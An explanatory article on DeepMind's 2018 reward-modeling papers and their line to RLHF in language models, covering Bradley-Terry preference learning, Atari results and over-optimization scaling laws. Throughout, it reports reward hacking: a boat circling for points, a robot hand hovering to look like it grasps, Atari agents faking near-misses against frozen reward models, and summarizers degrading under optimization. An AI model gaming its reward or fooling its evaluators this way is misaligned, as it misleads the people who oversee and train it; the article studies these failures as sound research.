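# DeepMind's reward modeling research in 2018

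## The missing reward function and the first experiments

Reward modeling trains AI agents for tasks that lack a ready-made measure of success. A person gives feedback on an agent's behavior, a neural network (the reward model) learns from that feedback to predict how much reward a behavior deserves, and the agent learns to maximize the predicted reward. In November 2018, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published two papers on the method, one of them with colleagues from OpenAI. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used it to train agents on video games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research agenda for extending it to much harder tasks. Most people now encounter the method in chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from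 human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces it from early uses in control problems to its current use as one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a usable assistant.

### Why the reward is missing

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and takes an action, such as a joystick movement. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. After each action, the reward function assigns a number, called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The term "reward" comes from psychology and neuroscience (ACM, 2025).

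Games suit RL because they come with a score or a winner. Tasks like answering email or running a business don't, so a programmer who wants to apply RL to them has to write a reward function, and usually settles for something easy to measure that roughly tracks the goal. An agent can then earn a high reward while doing badly at the goal itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

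This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward through a flaw in how reward is determined, without doing what the designer intended. Specifying the reward more carefully helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the block upside down. Designers could also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, but it is easy to forget one such condition. A better learning algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker algorithm would have missed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds no solution yet that keeps working as AI systems become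 more capable.

### Showing and judging

Instead of writing a reward function, a person can record demonstrations of the task. The agent then either copies them directly (imitation learning) or trains on a reward function that an algorithm has inferred from them (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods require a person who can do the task, which is a problem for tasks such as steering a simulated robot with many joints and no resemblance to a human body. Ibarz and colleagues also point out that an agent that only imitates cannot significantly outperform the person it copies.

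Judging is less demanding for the person, who has to recognize good behavior but doesn't have to produce it or know which of a hundred earlier actions led to it, because the RL algorithm works that out. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume in their agenda that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be no easier than giving one.

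An RL agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can grade. The reward model reduces the number of human judgments needed. Once it has learned from a few hundred or a few thousand of them, it can supply a reward at every step of the agent's experience, using only the compute needed to run a small neural network.

### The 2017 method, step by step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern RL could train agents from human comparisons. Others had already done this, but on small problems, often with features that programmers had chosen by hand. The 2017 team trained its agents on simulated robots and Atari games without access to the true reward.

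Training starts with an agent that acts more or less at random. Software selects pairs of clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and shows them side by side to a person. The person says which clip is better, that they are equal, or that it is impossible to tell. Every answer except "can't tell" becomes a preference label. Contractors gave most of the labels, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. For Atari, they were told to play the game for five minutes first, and then to pick the clip in which better things happen, ignoring how the agent had got into its situation.

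The next step is to fit the reward model to the labels. The model assigns a predicted reward to every time step, and adding these up over a clip gives the clip's total. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the totals of the two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first is then assumed to be

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds that one beats the other. If the reward model predicts totals of 2 and 1 for two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The scale and zero point of the learned reward therefore mean little by themselves, and the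 researchers rescaled the predictions before passing them to the agent.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%.

Fitting means adjusting the network to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible over all the stored labels:

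$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if they preferred the second, and one half each for a tie. With natural logarithms, a pair with predicted totals of 2 and 1 contributes the following.

| The person's answer | Loss, plain formula | Loss, assuming 10% random answers |
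|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Second clip is better | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Equal | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Can't tell | pair discarded | pair discarded |

An answer that contradicts the prediction produces a larger loss, so training changes the network's totals more. The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is very confident. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the lower one, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, and a single mis-click can do real damage. With the allowance, the loss is about 3.

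The agent trains by ordinary RL on the predicted rewards. In this setup, called online feedback, acting, labeling and fitting all run at the same time. As the agent gets better, the person sees clips of its new behavior, and the person's labels keep correcting the reward model. To choose which pairs to show, the team trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

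The weakest part of the scheme may be the assumption that people judge a clip by adding up the reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is about to hit a brick wall; in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The formula favors the first clip, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet. Most people would presumably favor the second. Knox and colleagues propose scoring clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in them fall short of the best available ones. In a grid-world task, this predicted people's preferences better and led to better-aligned agents. The objection may have less force for the 2017 labels, because the contractors were told to judge only the events they saw. Knox and colleagues suspect that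 training and the labeling interface can influence which kind of preference people express.

### Results

The first tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. With 700 labels from people, agents came close to the performance of ordinary RL on the true reward in most of these tasks. The team also used synthetic labels, which were always correct because a program generated them from the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behavior that usually leads to success. Labels from people ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which helped it learn.

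Atari was harder. The team collected 5,500 human labels on each of seven games and blacked out the on-screen score because it would have revealed the reward. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Q\*bert, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels usually did about as well as synthetic ones or a little worse. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels did better than ordinary RL. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so ordinary RL has little to learn from, but the contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

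The method is meant to train behavior for which no score exists, though benchmarks with a known score can test it. The best-known case is a backflip. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent also went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background, and that researchers who spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand got a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers provided the labels for these behaviors themselves, and the evidence of success is video because there was no score to report. The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labeling at the US minimum wage.

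One failure from this work comes up often in later discussions. In one set of tests, the team collected labels only at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels were synthetic, so human error cannot be the explanation. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that once feedback stops, the agent goes on to reach situations for which the reward model has no labels. If the model overestimates the reward in those situations, the agent seeks them out. Later labels can correct these overestimates, which is the main argument for online feedback.

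Collecting more labels later would not have fixed the other failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The reward model had learned the person's judgments correctly, but those judgments were wrong. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. This gave the person a better view of the task, but someone judging a more complicated task may not know what their view is missing.

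### From 2017 to November 2018

A reward model can learn from other kinds of feedback besides comparisons. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (June 2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues trained one on examples of finished tasks. Their agent moved colored blocks around a small grid in response to instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model received an instruction and a picture of the grid, and learned to tell correct end states, taken from a fixed set of examples, from states the agent had reached. The agent earned a reward of 1 whenever the model rated its current state as more likely correct than not. As the agent improved, more of its states were correct, but the model was still trained to treat them as failures. The researchers therefore dropped the 75% of the agent's states that looked most like successes, and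 the agent then completed 99.5% of its tasks. On a vaguer set of instructions, which asked for shapes built from blocks and had no programmed reward, it succeeded in 58% of 200 episodes that people checked by hand. Most failures came when other blocks were in the way. In another test, the researchers made red squares impossible to move. Success on the affected instructions fell from 98% to 52%, but further training of the agent with the original reward model, kept frozen, raised it to 69.3%, so what the model had learned about the instructions was still partly useful when the agent had to carry them out differently.

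Bahdanau did this work as an intern at DeepMind, and Jan Leike was one of the co-authors. Leike and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also worked together on the 2017 paper and both papers of November 2018. The 2017 paper had three authors from each organization: Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic from DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei from OpenAI. Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, also of OpenAI, joined Leike and Legg on the Atari paper, while Martic, David Krueger, Tom Everitt and Vishal Maini joined them on the agenda. The agenda treats the comparisons of 2017, the goal states of June 2018 and the new Atari work as prototypes of one approach, in which a model learns what to achieve and an agent learns how to achieve it. Ibarz and colleagues call the 2017 paper their direct predecessor. They kept its clips and its preference formula and added demonstrations, because an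 agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth comparing.

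## Teaching agents to play Atari from demonstrations and preferences

In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross a room full of hazards and reach a key before scoring any points. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never gets there. Clips of its play all look equally bad, so the reward model learns very little from people's comparisons of them. Preference labels also carry little information in general. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person comparing clips supplies a few hundred bits per hour, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. They used demonstrations to address both problems. A demonstration supplies more information because it records a choice among 18 possible joystick actions about 15 times per second. It also shows the agent parts of the game that it wouldn't find alone.

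### The training protocol

The demonstrations came from an earlier DeepMind project, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. An expert game tester played each game between three and nine times, which produced 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. The agent plays the game, and software picks pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play at random. An annotator, who may be a person or a program, labels the first 500 pairs.
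3. Optionally, software adds automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This gives 1,000 extra labels at no human cost.
4. The reward model trains on these labels. The agent then studies the demonstrations again, this time with a predicted reward attached to every step.
5. The agent goes through 500 rounds of RL. In each round it plays for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then labels clips from that play, and the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.

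The labeling rate falls during training, to half its initial value by 5 million steps and one eleventh by the end. The team tried the 2017 method of choosing clips on which several reward models disagree, but it did no better than random choice and slowed the updates, so they used a single reward model.

The agent learns by Q-learning, which means that it estimates the value of each possible action. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less. Training pushes the estimates toward consistency from one step to the next:

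$$Q(o_t, a_t) \approx r_{t+1} + 0.99 \, \max_a Q(o_{t+1}, a)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows, which comes from the reward model. The value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus 99% of the value of the best action at the next step. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.

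A demonstration shows what the player did but not how bad the alternatives were. The agent's value estimates for untried actions could be arbitrary, and it might choose whichever action happened to have the highest estimate. To prevent this, training adds a penalty whenever another action's value comes within a set margin of the demonstrated action's value. With a margin of 1, if the demonstrated action has a value of 5 and another has 4.5, the penalty is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the other value drops to 4. When Hester and colleagues removed this penalty in tests on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

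The agent learns from a memory that holds the demonstrations permanently, along with up to a million of its own recent steps. The current reward model computes a step's reward each time the agent revisits that step, and the memory doesn't store the result, so correcting the model also changes what the agent learns from old experience. The team tried sharing parts of the network between the agent and the reward model, since both process the same screens, but this made training unstable.

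### Games, labels and cost

The tests covered nine games, six of which were also in the 2017 paper. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. Each agent trained for 50 million steps without access to the score. For comparison, the team trained some agents only by imitation and others only from preferences.

The largest labeling schedule had 6,800 labels, which would take about nine hours at 750 labels an hour. Each label covers two clips of 25 steps, so all 6,800 cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience. Smaller schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, and the smallest would take a person an hour and a half.

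Most of the labels were synthetic, which let the team run each experiment that used them three times. Contractors with no RL experience labeled clips for a smaller set of experiments. These used 6,800 or 3,400 labels and no automatic labels, and the team ran each one once.

### Scores by game

The agents in the "learned reward" column below used demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and the automatic labels. The imitation and true-score results come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same demonstrations.

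| Game | Demonstrator's average | Imitation only | Learned reward | True score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
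| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

In their abstract, Ibarz and colleagues report that their method beat imitation in seven of nine games, but in their results section they report that it did so in every game except Private Eye. In their discussion, they link the figure of seven to about 1,000 comparisons, which matches the smallest schedule, while the results section covers all the schedules. In Private Eye, preference labels seriously hurt the agent's performance unless automatic labels were also used. With both, the agent reached the score of 52,000 shown in the table.

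Agents trained on the true score did better in seven games. The gap was modest in BeamRider and enormous in Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues say the comparison is unfair to their method because the other agents saw the score at every step. They expect that an agent shown the score on only 1% of its steps would do very badly, but they report no results for such an agent. The true-score figures are also averages over the best stretch of training, which raises them somewhat.

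Part of the gap arises because a label records which clip is better but not by how much, so a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other pairs happen to link the two amounts. This hurt the agent in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air and to deliver rescued divers. The labels did not show how much more a full load of divers is worth than shooting enemies. The agent also never learned to surface, because the team hid the end of each game from it and put a small penalty in its place. The extra shooting time gained by staying underwater outweighed that penalty.

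The choice of RL algorithm also mattered. Without demonstrations, the new Q-learning agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agent had scored 0. In BeamRider, it scored 3,000, compared with 10,000 for the 2017 agent.

The abstract describes performance in two games, Pong and Enduro, as "strictly superhuman". The comparison is with a single human demonstrator, who averaged −8 at Pong (the player's points minus the opponent's) and never finished a game ahead. The agent's Pong score of 19 out of a possible 21 is strong, but the 2017 agent had already reached 20 without demonstrations. In Enduro, the trained agents beat the demonstrator in every condition, and adding demonstrations lowered their scores. In six of the other games, the demonstrator scored much higher than the agent, 11 times as high in Montezuma's Revenge.

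### What the demonstrations added

Demonstrations made the largest difference in the games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on preferences alone made no progress. In Hero, more labels didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 labels beat 6,800 labels without demonstrations. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode of play, was enough for a significant improvement, and half did about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

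The demonstrations made little difference in most of the remaining games. The automatic labels could even do harm, since they always marked the demonstrator's play as better than the early agent's. They lowered scores in Breakout, where a good player tunnels through the bricks and bounces the ball around behind the wall, which the demonstrator never did.

The team tried gradually removing the penalty that ties the agent to the demonstrated actions. Enduro scores rose, as they had hoped, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell. The agent apparently still needed the demonstrations in those games long after it had started to learn from rewards. It was also sensitive to small visual differences between the demonstrations and its own screens. At one point, the black patch hiding the score was in a slightly different place in the two, and scores in the games that relied most on demonstrations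 dropped to zero. The team tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and taking other measures, but these hurt its performance.

### Why human labels did worse

BeamRider was the only game in which human labels worked better than synthetic ones, probably because the annotators gave credit for useful intermediate steps. In most games the two worked about equally well, even where the human labels were coarse. In Q\*bert, for example, the reward model trained by people didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two within a clip, but its total reward over 1,000 steps tracked the score well.

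Human labels did clearly worse than synthetic labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One cause was that the annotators got 5% to 10% of the labels wrong. The team tested the effect of such mistakes by deliberately corrupting synthetic labels. These error rates did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare there that most pairs of clips are ties, so each wrong label among the few informative ones presumably does more damage.

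The other cause was that the annotators taught a different goal from the one the score measures. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't punish death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so it was sometimes worth letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

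The instructions may have been part of the problem. The contractors had to judge only what they could see, and a clip of under two seconds often shows a hit but no point. The 2017 guide for Breakout, which Christiano and colleagues reprint, lists hitting the ball with the paddle first in its description of good play. If the 2018 annotators worked from the same guide, they were partly following instructions. More human labels did improve the results in Pong.

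Annotators also tried to steer exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent collected predicted reward by repeating something useless. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a review of the field by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes a related difficulty with direct praise and criticism. People may judge an action by whether it improves on what the agent currently does, so they stop praising it once the agent does it routinely. A reward model that treats early encouragement as a permanent goal will keep rewarding the first step toward the key. The 2018 setup may have made this worse because it kept every label, whereas the 2017 Atari runs used only the most recent 3,000.

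### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

Because the reward model keeps changing during training, an agent's good final score doesn't prove that the final reward model is sound. To test the final model, the team took the reward model from the best run on each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with online feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed.

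*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that DeepMind researchers compiled, describes what the agents did. In Hero, the agent fired shots that barely missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moved as if to grab the key but didn't. In Private Eye, it seemed about to capture a suspect but never did.

All three exploits involve reward that arrives too early. A label compares whole clips, so it gives no direct information about which of the 25 steps earned the reward. Suppose the agent grabs the key at step 20 of a clip. A reward model that puts the reward at step 15, as the agent reaches for the key, can fit the label as well as one that puts it at step 20. The agent can then collect the reward repeatedly by reaching for the key and backing off. These models were trained on synthetic labels, as in the 2017 Pong failure, so human error wasn't the cause. In their agenda, Leike and colleagues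 reprint one of the plots and describe this kind of exploit as possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and they conclude that online feedback is effective in preventing it in Atari games. This is plausible, because near misses that become a regular part of the agent's play appear in the clips, where new labels can correct the reward model. Even so, the team saw periods during online training when predicted reward rose while the score fell, especially when labels were noisy. Correction also requires an annotator who can tell a near miss from a success. A program that reads the score always can, but the robot hand of 2017 fooled people who were watching it. The human annotators labeled clips only about every six hours, during which the agent played roughly 1.2 million steps, a delay that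 is harmless in a video game but might not be elsewhere.

Online feedback also leaves the loopholes in the finished reward model, as the frozen test shows. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that if a learned reward cannot train a new agent, the method has produced a policy but hasn't really learned a reward function. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward model with a better algorithm.

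In one experiment, the researchers trained a simulated robot called Half-Cheetah to run. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labeling but kept the number of labels the same. With more training, the original agent did better, but new agents trained on its reward model did worse. This is probably because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the poor behavior that every new agent starts with.

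In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that with a single reward model, some new agents scored close to zero, because the model predicted high rewards in places the original agent had rarely visited. Averaging five reward models removed the problem. Ibarz and colleagues had dropped such averaging after seeing no benefit for the agent in training. McKinney and colleagues also saw almost no benefit for their original agent, only for the new ones. They caution that their environments were simple and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

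More recent work supports labeling an agent's current behavior. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a flawed hand-written reward and train an agent on it. They collect preferences between that agent's behavior and a reference policy's, use these preferences to correct the reward, and repeat. On tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, this took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

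## The 2018 agenda's five challenges and how they fared in language models

In their agenda, Leike and colleagues ask how reward modeling could work outside games, in settings that have no hidden score to check a learned reward against. They call the general problem of creating agents that behave as their user intends "agent alignment".

### The argument of the agenda

The reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it, so researchers can test each separately and swap in a more capable agent. However, new agents trained on the frozen Atari reward models did badly in three games.

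The proposal assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues support this by pointing out that most people can work out what someone else wants, and that neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labeled examples. If intentions are learnable in the same way, many safety problems reduce to the problem of learning them. The user would teach the reward model to give low rewards for resisting shutdown, causing irreversible side effects or cheating when unsupervised, instead of programming a safeguard against each.

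A short proof shows that a suitable reward function exists. An agent's history is the record of everything it has seen and done, and $H$ is the set of histories in which it behaves as intended. The proof uses a reward function that gives the agent a positive reward every few steps if its history so far is in $H$, and zero otherwise. An agent that maximizes this reward perfectly will keep its history in $H$, provided that some policy can do so regardless of chance events.

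The proof doesn't show that anyone can find this function. Writing it down would require knowing which histories belong to $H$, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. The network may be too small to represent the function, the user may not be able to supply enough labels, and the model may generalize wrongly from the labels it gets. The agent may also fail to maximize the reward. Leike and colleagues raise all these doubts and develop them in their five challenges.

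The 2018 agenda covers only the case of one agent and one user. It does not address whose preferences should count, how to combine the preferences of different people, or when an agent should disobey. The paper also warns that the agenda is a set of research questions, not a plan that would guarantee alignment.

### From Atari to chatbots

OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), starting with GPT-2, a model trained to predict web text. Here the policy is the model's rule for choosing the next word or piece of a word, and the reward model scores the finished text. Labelers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive. They preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 such choices over the original model's text 86% to 88% of the time.

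Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

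1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns from the rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model from step 1 trains by RL on the reward model's scores, using about 31,000 prompts.

Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

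Ibarz and colleagues had also started with demonstrations and then used preferences, but the citations don't show that InstructGPT took this sequence from them. Ouyang and colleagues cite the Atari paper as part of the early history of RLHF and credit their method to the two earlier language papers. Stiennon and colleagues mention the Atari paper only as related work in simulated environments. Fine-tuning a language model on human examples was already common practice. The agenda's influence is easier to document, because Ouyang and colleagues take their definition of alignment from it and Leike, by then at OpenAI, was one of the two team leads.

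All three projects train the policy $\pi$ to maximize a reward with a penalty attached:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The fraction is the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model $\pi_0$. If an answer has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start and $\beta = 0.1$, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

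The penalty keeps the model's text varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Without it, GPT-2 produced strings of repeated, disconnected words that scored well. InstructGPT's full objective also rewards predicting ordinary text, because RL had lowered the model's results on some standard language tests.

The agenda assumed a single user, whereas Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was aligned to these contractors, the researchers who instructed them and the customers who wrote the prompts, not to human values in general.

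### Amount of feedback

The first of the five challenges is whether people can afford to provide enough labels. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent with broad real-world knowledge might need far fewer, because it would already have concepts close to the user's intentions. They proposed using existing human-made data, either training on it without labels or annotating it. They estimated that annotating every feature-length film in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.

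Training on unlabeled text worked well enough that nobody had to annotate the films. GPT-2 learned a writing style from no more labels than the 2017 agents had needed for a single Atari game. InstructGPT learned to follow some instructions in languages other than English and to answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

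More labels bring diminishing returns. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Their dataset of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours to label, even though summaries of Reddit posts are quick to read.

Developers now have two ways to avoid some of this human labeling. One, used in *Constitutional AI*-style training, is to prompt a language model to label preferences according to a written principle. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), for example, prompts a model to choose which of two answers better fits a stated principle, however good the answers are in other respects. The other is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code. Such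 checks suit mathematics and programming better than advice or essays. Developers publish too little about their training to show what share of human labels the two methods have replaced.

### Feedback distribution

The second challenge is that the agent reaches situations for which the reward model has no labels, which was the problem behind the 2017 Pong failure. Leike and colleagues wanted the model to be accurate even in situations the agent had never reached, so that it could steer the agent toward good ones and away from bad ones. They knew of no principled solution. Their main practical remedy was online feedback, which had worked in Atari games.

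The evidence from language models is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues found that online feedback made no difference for writing style. For summaries, about 65% of the time, labelers preferred the model trained with online feedback to one trained on the same number of labels of the original model's text. The researchers caution that training runs vary a lot.

Online feedback was also hard to run. A bug in labeling, reward modeling or RL could stop all three, and by the time the team found a careless labeler, some of that person's labels might already have entered training. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected labels in large batches and retrained between batches. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through RL.

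The penalty for drifting partly makes up for this by discouraging answers unlike those the labelers saw. It is not among the agenda's ten remedies. Unlike online feedback, it discourages unfamiliar answers even when they are good.

### Reward hacking

Leike and colleagues distinguished reward gaming, in which an agent exploits errors in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They considered gaming the more pressing danger and, to counter it, proposed online feedback and deliberately searching for the reward model's weaknesses. They described existing examples of tampering as somewhat contrived. One was a flaw in the game Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code, which could in theory let an agent write its own score.

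Reward gaming soon appeared in language models. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers increasingly hard against one reward model, people at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually, summaries with higher predicted rewards were worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against a small model and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

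$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one the small model scores highest. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty's. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline came later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

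Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. If the model's score were the true score plus independent noise, then under fairly mild assumptions harder optimization would bring smaller gains than expected, but no losses. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are better within that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Over-optimization is therefore largely a result of the feedback distribution problem, and the accuracy the agenda assumes depends on how hard the agent optimizes. InstructGPT's reward model predicted its labelers' choices about as often as they agreed with each other, but that result covers ordinary answers, not those that RL finds after long optimization.

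In these experiments, the drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers suspect that other training settings might change this. They expect repeated rounds of feedback to help more. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$ and starts with a newly trained reward model, summing the RL formula over the rounds gives an extra gold score of $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, which the researchers did not test.

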